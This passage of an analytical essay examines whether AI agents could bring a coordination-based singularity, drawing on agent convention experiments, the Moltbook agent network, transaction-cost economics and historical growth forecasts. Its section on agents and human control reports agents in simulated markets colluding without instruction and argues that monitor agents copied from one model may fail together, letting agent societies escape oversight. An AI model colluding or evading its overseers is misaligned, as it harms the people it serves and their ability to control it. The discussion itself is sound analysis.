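Even if several distinct perspectives really do take part, they all come from one set of weights, which anyone with the file can copy as a unit. From the outside, this is a single machine that has become better at reasoning. Good's argument requires nothing more, and he never assumed that an ultraintelligent machine would reason from only one perspective.

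### How separate agents agree on a convention

Experiments with separate agents bear more directly on the organisational definition. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents could settle on a convention with nobody in charge. They used groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each game, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see only its last five games, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

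At first the letters seldom matched. Then one letter became slightly more common, produced more matches and spread. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed.

In a version with only two letters, agents chose between them about equally in their first game, yet the groups settled on one letter more often than the other. The bias appeared when agents had mixed experiences to interpret. In one case, with the letters M and Q, agents that had failed to match in both of their first two games chose M next 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two letters throughout that history, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing the agents individually, before they had any history, would have shown no bias. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent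 Societies*, conclude more broadly that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee that a population of them will be aligned.

The researchers could also overturn a settled convention by adding enough agents that always used the other letter. The whole group then switched to that letter. The number of agents required depended on which letter the group had already adopted.

These agents produced a shared convention that no one had designed, but it was very limited. The researchers supplied the letters and rewarded agents for matching, and the letters did not stand for anything, unlike the signs invented by the children whom Bohn and colleagues studied. Lee and colleagues add that the agents were essentially alike and had no individual objectives that might have brought them into conflict.

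### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, is a much larger test. It opened in January 2026. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on their owners' computers. Every 30 minutes, the program fetches a list of instructions from Moltbook and follows them. Evans and colleagues say that the two platforms offer "embryonic glimpses" of the society they expect.

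The early evidence is not encouraging. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. A post typically received its first comment within 55 seconds, but 91% of the agents that posted never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with between 22% and 60% on human platforms. About 65% of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they were answering, and 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched the interests in their own profile. Long discussions were difficult to collect in full, so some of these figures may understate how much agents replied to one another, although the researchers later collected more than 7,000 of the busiest discussions completely.

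Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether agents change by taking part in a society of agents. They compared the meaning of posts from day to day. The average content soon stabilized, but individual posts remained as varied as before, and agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No agent kept its influence for long. Agents often made up the influential community members they referred to.

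*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026), however, reports that early studies found networks of agents resemble human ones in some ways, with very uneven levels of activity and a few central members. But a site can have this structure without much conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents are being social or only performing "as if" they were, and leaves open that social behaviour among agents may look quite unlike human conversation.

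Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of the agents' behaviour, including how little they exchange with one another, to the instructions in the files they download. They identified six changes to these files from 41 archived snapshots and compared activity before and after. Limits on how often agents could post took effect at once. Advice to vote for good posts had no effect until the site made voting an explicit step in the checklist. When the site redesigned the checklist at the beginning of March, daily posts fell by half.

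Moltbook's operators therefore wrote the rules that work there, and the agents developed hardly any of their own. This is partly encouraging for institutional alignment, because agents followed a procedure when it was spelled out, as a role protocol would require. But they ignored the kind of general expectation that human institutions also depend on. Access keys that agents had published by mistake stayed online because there was no effective moderation.

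The results may reflect these particular agents more than agents in general. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents kept no memory from one session to the next, although Li and colleagues list memory as one of the platform's features. If the agents did forget most of what had happened to them, it is not surprising that they formed no relationships. All the data come from the first few months of 2026, and agents with better memories and something to gain from cooperating might behave differently.

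Lee and colleagues argue that to form a real society, agents would need objectives of their own, shared rules, the freedom to make decisions, and lasting interaction on a large scale. A team of agents that plan, write and review a computer program does not qualify, because the agents all serve one goal. Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system has all four properties.

### Firms and markets with cheap transactions

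AI agents could change human institutions without forming a society of their own. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why firms exist when people could buy what they need on a market. Using a market costs money, because buyers have to find suppliers, agree on terms, write contracts and check the work. A firm avoids some of these transaction costs by employing people directly. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents may soon do this searching, negotiating, contracting and checking very cheaply. If they do, firms will change what they make themselves and what they buy.

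Some invented figures show how. Suppose that a firm needs a report translated:

| Option | Translation | Supervision or transaction costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, before agents | £75 | £25 | £100 |
| Outside supplier, before agents | £80 | £30 | £110 |
| Outside supplier, with agents | £80 | £5 | £85 |
| Employee, with agents | £75 | £5 | £80 |

Suppose that before AI agents, a firm uses its own employee for work that an outside supplier could do. If agents reduce only the cost of dealing with outsiders, the firm switches to the supplier and needs fewer staff. But if agents also make it cheaper to supervise employees, the firm keeps the work in-house. Cheap agents could therefore make firms smaller or larger, depending on which costs fall further. Shahidi and colleagues predict large shifts but don't say which way most of them will go.

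They also think agents could make better kinds of market practical. For example, economists have known since 1962 how to match applicants with jobs so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. Each applicant applies to a first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best candidates and rejects the rest. Those rejected apply to their next choice, and so on until no further applications are possible. This requires everyone to rank their options, which few people would do for thousands of jobs. An agent could work out a ranking from its user's past choices and a written description of what they want. Hayek admired prices because they let people coordinate while knowing very little, and agents might let markets use far more of what people know.

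Making transactions easier also creates problems. An applicant gains by having an agent write a tailored letter to every employer, but when all applicants do this, employers have too many letters to read. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may have to charge for messages or posts. The company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. The arXiv cap has a similar purpose. One person could also pose as thousands of customers, so markets may need a way to prove that each account belongs to a different person, perhaps by scanning irises.

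It is also unclear who would benefit. Sellers may respond to shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. Economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. A shopping site's own agent may steer customers towards whatever is most profitable for the site, and the site may restrict access for agents that customers bring themselves.

Despite the title, Shahidi and colleagues set superintelligence aside and expect supply and demand to govern the results. The change could still be a singularity in the sense that it defeats prediction, because familiar economic forces could produce institutions that nobody foresaw. Supply and demand continued to operate through the industrial revolution, for example, yet Malthus's forecast failed.

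### Many agents and human control

Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a single all-powerful machine leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". They may be right about the machine, but a society of agents could also escape human control. They themselves observe that no individual member can fully control how a corporation or state acts. Shalizi made a similar point about markets and bureaucracies.

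The article stresses that humans "remain in the loop". With a trillion agents and eight billion people, there would be 125 agents for every person, including children. People could check only a small part of what the agents did, so other agents would have to do most of the checking. The checkers might fail in the same way as the agents they checked, especially if both were copies of one model. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer restrain each other because they want different things and notice different facts, but two copies with the same training may not restrain each other, whatever their roles.

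Agents from competing firms could cause the opposite problem by cooperating when they should compete. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which agents in simulated markets colluded and divided customers among themselves without being told to. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how widely power is spread, since a million agents with the same aims could behave much like the single mind that Evans and colleagues dismiss.

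### Could people and AI become one unit?

In several of the major transitions, separate organisms became parts of a new individual that natural selection could act on. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and their AI devices could go through such a transition quite soon.

The argument starts from an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. Researchers put an equal mixture, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the communities were still yellow. In a control where communities were chosen at random, the faster-growing green strain took over. The wells and the researchers, rather than anything the bacteria did, made selection act on whole communities,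 an arrangement Rainey calls "ecological scaffolding". If it continues, selection should favour bacteria that keep the mixture balanced by themselves, and the scaffold will no longer be necessary.

Rainey gives the equivalent conditions for people and AI:

1. *Interactions that affect fitness.* A device must influence its owner's survival or number of children. Phones already affect people's health and their choice of partner.
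2. *Inheritance.* When people have children, they copy what their own AI has learned onto the children's devices.
3. *A scaffold.* A law or custom obliges everyone to carry a device and pass on its contents, until people and devices depend on each other so much that they need no rule.

One objection is that hammers also help people survive and pass from parents to children, yet nobody considers a carpenter and a hammer one organism. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but replies that an AI device learns from its owner and responds immediately, so the two could become dependent on each other much faster. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what children inherit.

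Timing is a greater difficulty. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, while companies replace AI models within months, so whatever parents copied would be obsolete long before selection had much effect. If every family's device also receives updates from the same few companies, a child's AI will resemble a stranger's as closely as the parents', which removes the inherited differences that selection needs. Carmel and colleagues call the line of research that includes Rainey's proposal "more speculative" than the others in their collection.

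A person and an AI could meet all of Rainey's conditions and still not think as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats these as separate questions and describes five levels of cognitive integration. At the lowest, a person uses AI as a tool and could stop without having to think differently. At the highest, the person and the AI jointly maintain a memory of events, and each can revise it in ways that change how the other reasons later. A navigation system falls well short of this, even if its owner depends on it to get around. Shi considers the top level "not established", but thinks some current agents may reach the level below it, where the human and the AI depend on a shared history. The organisational definition requires neither evolutionary nor cognitive union, since people and agents could coordinate in new ways while remaining separate,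 as buyers and sellers do.

### The five questions

1. *New carrier or code?* A trained model is a new carrier, and if Qi is right it can carry skills that writing could not. There is little sign of a new code. Agents on Moltbook write to one another in human language, and the letters in Ashery and colleagues' game had no meaning.
2. *New institutions?* Mostly proposals so far. Websites have begun to charge agents for access, and Moltbook's instruction files do govern behaviour, but people designed both. Institutional alignment remains an idea.
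3. *A jump in pace?* Nobody has measured the relevant quantity, which for Qi would be how quickly a skill spreads from the first expert to everyone who needs it. Moltbook's agents produced over a million posts in 40 days, but that is a measure of output and shows nothing about learning.
4. *Unforeseeable?* Partly. Economists can already predict some effects of cheap transactions, including the congestion. The bias in the naming game is a small example of something that tests on individual agents would have missed, though anyone who had watched a few groups play could have predicted it.
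5. *More processing power in the single unit?* Yes. The models that agents run on have improved greatly over the same period in which agents began to deal with one another, so any transition now under way combines both changes. It would be easier to tell them apart if a society of agents achieved something that one copy of the same model, given the same total computing time, could not.

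## What the cases share, and whether the definition holds

The answers for the six cases, in short form:

| Case | New carrier or code? | New coordination or institutions? | Jump in pace? | Unforeseeable? | More processing power in the single unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and the genetic code | Yes, both | Probably | Unknown | Probably | Probably |
| Language | Yes, both | Yes, perhaps in stages | Unclear | Yes | Brains grew earlier; wiring unknown |
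| Writing and the early state | New carrier; code mostly borrowed from speech | Yes | In some places | In part | No |
| Industry | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, over centuries | Yes | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Not required | Not required | Predicted if *p* is above 1 | In part | Yes, or better software on the same chips |
| Society of AI agents | New carrier, no clear new code | Mostly proposals | Unmeasured | In part | Yes |

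All four past cases brought new coordination, or probably did. Prediction also failed to some degree in each, though less completely for writing. Otherwise the cases differ considerably. The genetic code and language each introduced a new code, whereas industry stored information mostly in old ways and depended on new institutions such as the corporation and the research laboratory.

The best support for the organisational definition would be a case where the answer is yes to the first four questions and no to the fifth. No past case fits this pattern, because none clearly combines a new code with unchanged processors. Brains did not change with writing or industry, but these two cases have the weakest claims to a new code. The genetic code and language have the strongest claims, but cells probably became more capable along with the code, and the brain's wiring may have changed along with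 language.

The agreement on coordination is also weaker evidence than it looks. Writers chose most of these cases because they were already interested in how life and societies organise themselves. Someone who started from improvements in processors might have included the growth of the brain in *Homo erectus* and found a different common factor. New forms of coordination are also very common, and they came with many things nobody calls singularities, such as monasteries, insurance and football leagues.

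### Stars, money and the internet

If new organisation is enough to define a singularity, there may be a great many of them. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, uses the word for any major evolutionary milestone, including stars, life, multicellular organisms, language and scores of others.

Chaisson ranks systems by how much energy flows through each unit of their mass every second. The Sun's output is enormous, but so is its mass. In watts per kilogram, some of the figures are:

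| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Average car, while running | 100 |

By this measure, a car is more complex than its driver's brain. Chaisson accepts such results and warns that the measure does not necessarily reflect intelligence. The figure for society is partly an effect of the method, which divides all the energy people use by the mass of the people alone and leaves out the mass of the machines that use most of it. The measure is also little help in deciding what counts as a singularity, because Chaisson's graph of it over 14 billion years is a smooth curve that gets steeper.

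The organisational definition at least excludes stars, which pass no stored information on to other stars. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen offers a way to narrow it further. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, he expects a "metasystem transition", Valentin Turchin's term for the emergence of a higher level of organisation, as when single cells became parts of an animal. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* defines this more exactly as the creation of a control system that selects among the states of existing control systems. A free-living cell regulates its own division, whereas in an animal, signals from the rest of the body influence whether a cell divides, and the cell's older machinery then carries out the division.

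This rule excludes stars and printing presses, but Heylighen thinks the next such transition will grow out of the internet. People there often cooperate through what biologists call stigmergy, in which traces left by one individual in a shared environment prompt another to act. For example, one Wikipedia reader corrects a date and a later reader sees the change and adds a source, though the two have never met or made a plan. Heylighen expects this kind of cooperation to turn the web into a "global brain". It is certainly coordination, but calling it control is a stretch. A cell that ignores the body's signals may become a tumour, while an editor who ignores other editors usually only loses a dispute over the text.

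Printing is fairly easy to exclude, because it only made existing scripts quicker and cheaper to copy. The same reasoning applies to much of the internet. Heylighen estimates that a courier on horseback delivered a letter at about 0.03 bits per second, the telegraph carried 3, and fibre-optic cables carry billions. Transmission became some 100 billion times faster in 200 years, but most of what people send one another is still words, sounds and pictures.

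Software is harder to exclude. The instructions in a program stand for operations by convention, and a machine carries them out. Compilers translate code into a form the machine can run, and many are written in the same language they translate. Software therefore comes closer than writing does to meeting the three conditions that Prokopenko and colleagues set for their bottlenecks, including the condition that a code helps to specify its own interpreter. A strict rule about codes would exclude money, printing and the cables of the internet, as well as writing and industry, the two cases in which brains stayed the same. But it might have to admit the computer, which would suit Kurzweil.

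Money is hard to classify under any looser rule, because it lets strangers trade with little trust and prices carry information between people who never meet. Shin and colleagues found that money, writing and texts tended to grow together in early states, so it may be best to treat money as part of the same transition as writing.

A better rule would be based on effects. Anyone who calls a change a singularity should have to name a general pattern that held before it and failed after it. For industrialization, this is the pattern Malthus described, in which population growth holds down wages. For the early state, it might be that a community can keep track of only as many debts and duties as its members can remember. Printing does not seem to have overturned any pattern this general, though a historian of the Reformation might disagree. Many cases would still be disputed, but evidence could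 settle some of them.

### Codes and new individuals

Biologists have a similar dispute about the list of major transitions. In *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, La, Grochau-Wright and colleagues (2025) point out that Maynard Smith's first paper on the subject was only about how small units became parts of larger ones. Changes in how organisms pass on information were added to the theory later. La and colleagues think this addition made the list a mixture of events with different causes.

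Transitions in individuality seem to follow much the same course. Cooperating units can do things they could not do alone. Cheats then exploit the cooperators, so the group needs some way to limit cheating. Members begin to specialise, some in reproduction and others in keeping the group alive, until none can survive alone. This explains how cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies. It doesn't explain the genetic code or language, because neither created a new unit for natural selection to act on. Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, therefore recommends removing both from the list. Under the organisational definition, they are also the two cases with a clear new code.

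A uniform list is useful partly because it lets people infer things about one case from another. *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) treats transitions in individuality as a natural kind, a group of things whose properties tend to occur together. A biologist who finds a division of labour in a new kind of colony therefore has reason to look for cooperation too. Inferences from the genetic code to language are much riskier because, as Saberi notes, "information" means something different in each, and different evolutionary pressures produced them.

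Szathmáry replied to this criticism in 2015. According to Saberi's summary, he argued that new individuals and new ways of passing on information are separate ideas, but that in practice the first often depends on the second. For example, a liver cell carries the same genes as a nerve cell, but it has to produce more liver cells when it divides. It does this by passing on chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Animals with specialised tissues could not have evolved without some such system. Herron and the philosopher Samir Okasha remain unconvinced, because the connection is still vague for other items on the list. Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell would give up looking for a single kind of event and call the transitions "turning points".

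Herron's proposal weakens the organisational definition less than it might seem to. Leaving language off a list of new individuals doesn't make it less important, and Saberi accepts that there can be several legitimate lists. But each list needs a uniform definition and detailed explanations of its members, and Saberi thinks the informational list fails because "information" is too vague. Prokopenko and colleagues set much more precise conditions, but by their own count only the genetic code and language meet them. If industry is added to the list, its members have little in common except coordination.

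The organisational definition therefore probably covers several kinds of event. It could still be useful, as the word "famine" is. Droughts, wars and crop diseases can all cause famines, and it makes sense to study famines together because of what they do to people. But rainfall records from one famine would not help predict another caused by war. Arguments from the genetic code to AI risk a similar mistake, using evidence about one event to predict another with different causes.

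### Vinge's requirement

Vinge would object that a singularity requires superhuman intelligence. Supporters of the organisational view can reply that institutions can already do more than any one of their members. No single person knows everything it takes to run a national railway. Prokopenko and colleagues quote Barron and colleagues' observation that language lets groups divide computations too complex for any individual, and Heylighen makes a similar point about Wikipedia and Google's search engine.

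Heylighen goes further in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to David Chalmers. The paper's premise is that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the outside world through the senses and the body, so it could not arise in a closed system. On this view, superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies.

The trouble with this reply is that an institution can know more than its members, and do more at once, and still be unable to think of anything that none of them could. If a thousand people can't prove a theorem separately, they may not be able to prove it together either. The AI models that settled long-open mathematical questions in 2026 outdid the whole research community as well as each mathematician in it. Their success is also evidence against the claim that superhuman intelligence has to be distributed.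 The evidence isn't conclusive, because mathematics is probably the subject in which having a body matters least, and because the models learned from text that many people wrote.

If institutions were superhuman in Good's sense, they should be able to design better institutions, which would design better ones still. Corporations and laboratories have been trying to improve research, including the way they organise it, since about 1870. DeLong estimates that technology has grown 2% a year since then, which is nothing like an explosion. Either institutions are not superhuman in Good's sense, or the returns to improving them diminish too quickly to produce an explosion.

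Vinge's requirement of a superhuman mind still fails as a general rule. It fits language reasonably well, since people who could talk would have been superhuman by the standards of *Homo erectus*, but it does not fit writing or industry. Malthus's forecast failed even though the people who proved it wrong had brains no better than his. A superior mind would make old forecasts fail, but a change in organisation can do so too.

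### Can hardware and organisation be separated?

Chaisson prefers to study energy because storing and processing information both require it, and every past transition did need some physical capacity. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but takes 20 to 25% of its energy. Cooking probably helped our ancestors to support larger brains, because it let them get more calories from the same food. Later societies used far more energy than their members ate. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, gives these rough estimates:

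| Society | Energy use per person per day (kcal) |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 4,000 |
| Early farmers | 12,000 |
| Industrial societies about 200 years ago | 35,000 |
| World average, about 2013 | 55,000 |
| Developed countries, about 2013 | 265,000 |

Energy use per person roughly tripled with farming and again with early industry. A person needs only 2,000 to 3,000 kcal of food a day, so most of the increase went to animals, trade, workshops and machines. Any explanation of the early state by its records, or of industry by its markets, also has to allow for this extra energy.

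Hardware can be necessary for a transition without triggering it. On most estimates, brains grew long before language appeared and then stayed the same through the rise of writing and industry, so brains and organisation can change separately, at least for a while. Organisation is much harder to separate from energy, because the growth of states depended on farming and the growth of industry depended on coal.

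Trained AI models make it harder to separate a change in the carrier of knowledge from a change in the thinker. A child's brain is distinct from the language it learns, since the same child could have grown up speaking a different one. In a model, the same weights store what it has learned and determine how it reasons, so a better model is both a new version of the carrier and a more capable thinker. Researchers can still hold the chips fixed, but if new weights then produced a sudden advance, one side could attribute it to the new carrier and the other to the more capable thinker.

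### A more defensible definition

In light of these objections, the organisational definition could be reworded as follows:

> A singularity is a change after which some general regularity in life or human affairs no longer holds for those involved, mainly because they have begun to coordinate through a new carrier, code or set of institutions.

The definition includes "for those involved" because older forms of life and society often survive. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler levels of organisation persist alongside more complex ones. Bacteria did not disappear when animals evolved, and Malthus's rule stopped applying to England long before it stopped applying to many other countries. Ulam's remark that life in its familiar form would have to end is too strong for any of the past cases.

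The phrase "mainly because" means a claim can be wrong. If coal turned out to explain nearly all of the escape from Malthus's rule, industry would not meet the definition. This is a real possibility, since Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates suggest that coal explains a good part of it. The definition allows processors to improve at the same time, as they are doing now, but that improvement must not be the main reason the old regularity fails.

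Unlike the intelligence explosion, this definition can explain how human life changed so much between the first cities and the first computers, even though brains did not, and why a powerful ability can have little effect for centuries. Indian arithmetic was one such ability before it reached Europe, if Benzon and Hays have the history right. The definition also draws attention to Lean's role in the mathematics of 2026.

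In Good's theory, progress runs away if capability speeds up its own improvement strongly enough (*p* above 1), and anyone who knew the numbers could work out when. But the organisational definition doesn't explain why one transition should lead to another, or how soon, and its supporters cannot yet say what a transition driven by AI would consist of. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that society may face another coding threshold. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that language is society's operating system and that AI has "hacked" it, but they acknowledge that the nature of the threshold "remains unresolved".

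Good's theory also better explains who might be left out. If AI's advantage lies mostly in new ways of coordinating, people can learn to take part, much as the Vai took up writing, but if it lies in intellect, they may be unable to, like Yudkowsky's chimpanzees.

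## What the organisational definition implies for forecasting

The organisational definition gives no date for the next transition, so forecasters usually estimate one by extending the pattern of gaps between earlier transitions. Robin Hanson did this with the size of the economy, William Benzon with the media in which people think, and Andrey Korotayev with lists of major events. All three found that the gaps had been shrinking.

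### Hanson's growth modes

Nobody kept accounts for most of human history. But most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so economists can estimate what the world produced from how many people there were. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took 54 such estimates going back two million years, most of them from DeLong, and looked for a curve to fit them. A simple hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponential curves had an average error of 1.7%. Each curve represents a growth mode, a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval:

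| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC, where the data start |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. Hanson attributes this to industry replacing the older mode slowly, so that growth is still a mixture of the two.

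Growth became about 250 times faster with farming (224,000 ÷ 909) and about 60 times faster with industry (909 ÷ 15). If the next jump is of similar size, the new doubling time will be between

15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

and

15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks.

At the slower rate the economy would grow 16-fold in a year, and at the faster rate about 100,000-fold. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes Hanson giving a different doubling time of "a week to a month". That roughly matches the 9 to 38 days implied by the table's 6.3-year doubling time, but doesn't follow from a 15-year doubling time.

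The date of the jump is much less certain than its size. Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for about as many doublings as an earlier one did. In the three-curve model this gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on the earlier mode, and two of those dates had already passed. Counting the doublings differently gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the start of industry's dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020.

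Even the size of the jump depends on how one divides up the past. A sum of four exponentials fits the data nearly as well, with an error of 1.8%, and gives a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

Foresight's essay objects that jumps of constant size would themselves lead to infinite growth in a finite time. If each mode lasted nine doublings and was 100 times faster than the one before, industry, which doubles every 15 years, would last 135 years. The next mode would last 16 months, the one after that five days, and all the remaining modes would be over within hours. The essay instead suggests that jumps shrink by a factor of four, from 250 to 60 to 15, so the next jump would bring the doubling time down to one year. It calls this a shot in the dark, and two past jumps are too few to show that the factor is falling.

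Hanson's growth modes are a poor guide to organisational transitions. Language falls within the hunting mode and writing within the farming mode, and neither has its own jump in the growth rate. The data may simply have missed a jump for language, since the series has only two estimates from before 10,000 BC. Industry is the only transition that both accounts recognise, and Hanson's interpretation of it is partly organisational. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that in the new mode knowledge spread through networks of specialists instead of from neighbour to neighbour. If so, a forecaster in 1750 could have found the future growth rate of the whole economy in a small part of it, scientific publishing.

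### Benzon's powers of ten

Benzon dates the four cultural ranks to very roughly 50,000, 5,000, 500 and 50 years ago. The next number in the series is five, so a fifth rank should have begun to emerge in 2012, five years before *Redefining the Coming Singularity* appeared in May 2017. A sixth would have followed half a year before the essay, a seventh less than three weeks before it, and all the remaining ranks by the day Benzon posted it.

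Any series of dates counted backwards from the present, each a tenth as long ago as the one before, converges on the present. Someone who had written down the same four round numbers in 1990 would have found infinitely many ranks arriving in 1990.

Benzon raises the extrapolation but rejects it. He writes that people have to think a new system of thought into existence, and that it takes time and effort to get beyond the system in which they grew up. That is a good reason to doubt that human thinkers would produce a new rank every five years, but a weaker one if machines do some of the thinking. Even then, a new rank has to spread beyond a few gifted people, and faster machines do not obviously shorten the time it takes to change schools, professions and laws.

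### A hyperbola through all of history

Korotayev's data run from the formation of the Milky Way to the sequencing of the human genome. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled the list of 27 milestones, and Kurzweil had used it in his 2005 book as evidence of exponential acceleration. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap between milestones into a rate by dividing one year by the length of the gap, and then searched for the date that gave the best fit. The result was

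*y* = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)

where *y* is the number of milestones per year and *t* is the calendar year. In AD 29 the rate was about one per thousand years, and in 1829 about one per century. The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate (*R*² = 0.999). It is a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029, not the exponential that Kurzweil had taken it for.

A second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, gave almost the same curve and a date of 2027. Panov and Modis had no sources in common, and their lists differ a good deal. Korotayev takes the agreement as evidence of a real regularity in the evolution of complexity. However, he thinks change is more likely to begin slowing after 2029 than to keep accelerating.

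The agreement has a simpler explanation. If the rate is about 2 divided by the time remaining, each gap is about half the time remaining. A list has this property whenever its compiler chooses events evenly by order of magnitude, with a few from the last century, a few from the last thousand years, a few from the last ten thousand and so on. The hyperbola then reaches infinity close to when the compiler was writing. Panov and Modis used different books, but they and the writers they relied on all lived at about the same time.

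Modis (2012) makes much the same criticism of the data in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, pointing out that people remember recent events better than distant ones and that this alone could produce the crowding of milestones. When an acquaintance said that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, Modis wondered whether Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would in a thousand years.

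The list has other weaknesses. Modis made it by looking for clusters among 302 events from 15 timelines, only 12 of which were independent. One timeline came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis complains that Kurzweil then counted an average of the other timelines as one more independent source. He also warns that a high *R*² proves little about a curve. That applies to Korotayev's fit too, because dates that span ten powers of ten will lie near a line on a logarithmic graph even if many are wrong by half.

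Modis believes that all such growth eventually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis updates the original forecasts and notes that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which appeared. The S-curve puts the next one at around 2033. But identifying milestones requires judgement, and an AI researcher might well name one from the past few years. S-curves also depend on the choice of data. Modis's world population curve levels off at about 9 billion when based on the twentieth century, and at 1.75 trillion when based on the last 2,000 years.

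In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the most famous hyperbola to the previous two millennia of human population. They found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, an exact day they seem to have chosen as a joke. That date has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Does economic history point to another acceleration?

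Hyperbolic growth has remained more plausible for economic output than for population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, the growth rate can rise as the economy grows, and random shocks such as plagues and wars can push it off course for a long time. Most of the actual figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, output went to infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years.

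A simple example explains the acceleration. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Twice as many workers with twice the equipment and skills produce twice as much. Better technology doubles output again, to 4, because everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas only one person at a time can use a spade. Reinvestment also quadruples, adding 4 units to each input instead of 1, so each rises from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by 9 in the second generation, to 36, compared with 4 in the first.

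Roodman begins the series in 10,000 BC partly because of language. Before people could talk, he suggests, an invention may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. The feedback in the model therefore depends on language to spread inventions, but the model leaves language out.

Ben Garfinkel thinks the historical evidence for this acceleration is very weak. His 2020 paper, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. The best-known source for the claim is a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, whose figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Newer archaeological data are only rough, and the best of them are a slightly poor fit for the claim. Growth certainly sped up around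 the industrial revolution, but a single shift in how the economy grew would explain that at least as well as a long acceleration.

Roodman replies that the growth rate does not have to rise in strict proportion to output, because any lasting tendency for it to rise eventually leads to infinite output. He estimates that each doubling of the economy raised its growth rate by a little under half. In a comment under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, since a 50% error in the population of AD 1 would remove the apparent acceleration, but he thinks this only leaves more uncertainty. He argues that a series of separate growth modes needs more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and fits very badly after 1500, where the data are best. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a middle position, calling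 the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

Roodman's own checks give Garfinkel some support. When he fitted the model only to data before 1820, the actual figure for 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to predict them included the earlier growth. So the nineteenth century looks like a break, as one would expect from the organisational definition. Growth since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts.

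Falling birth rates in rich countries are a plausible cause of the recent slowdown. In older societies more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas, but lower birth rates have broken that loop. Tom Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that growth could accelerate again if extra output once more produced extra population. AI systems that do research could serve as that extra population, since a richer economy can run more of them. This mechanism is a better reason to expect an acceleration than the shape of the growth curve, and it doesn't depend on estimates of ancient populations.

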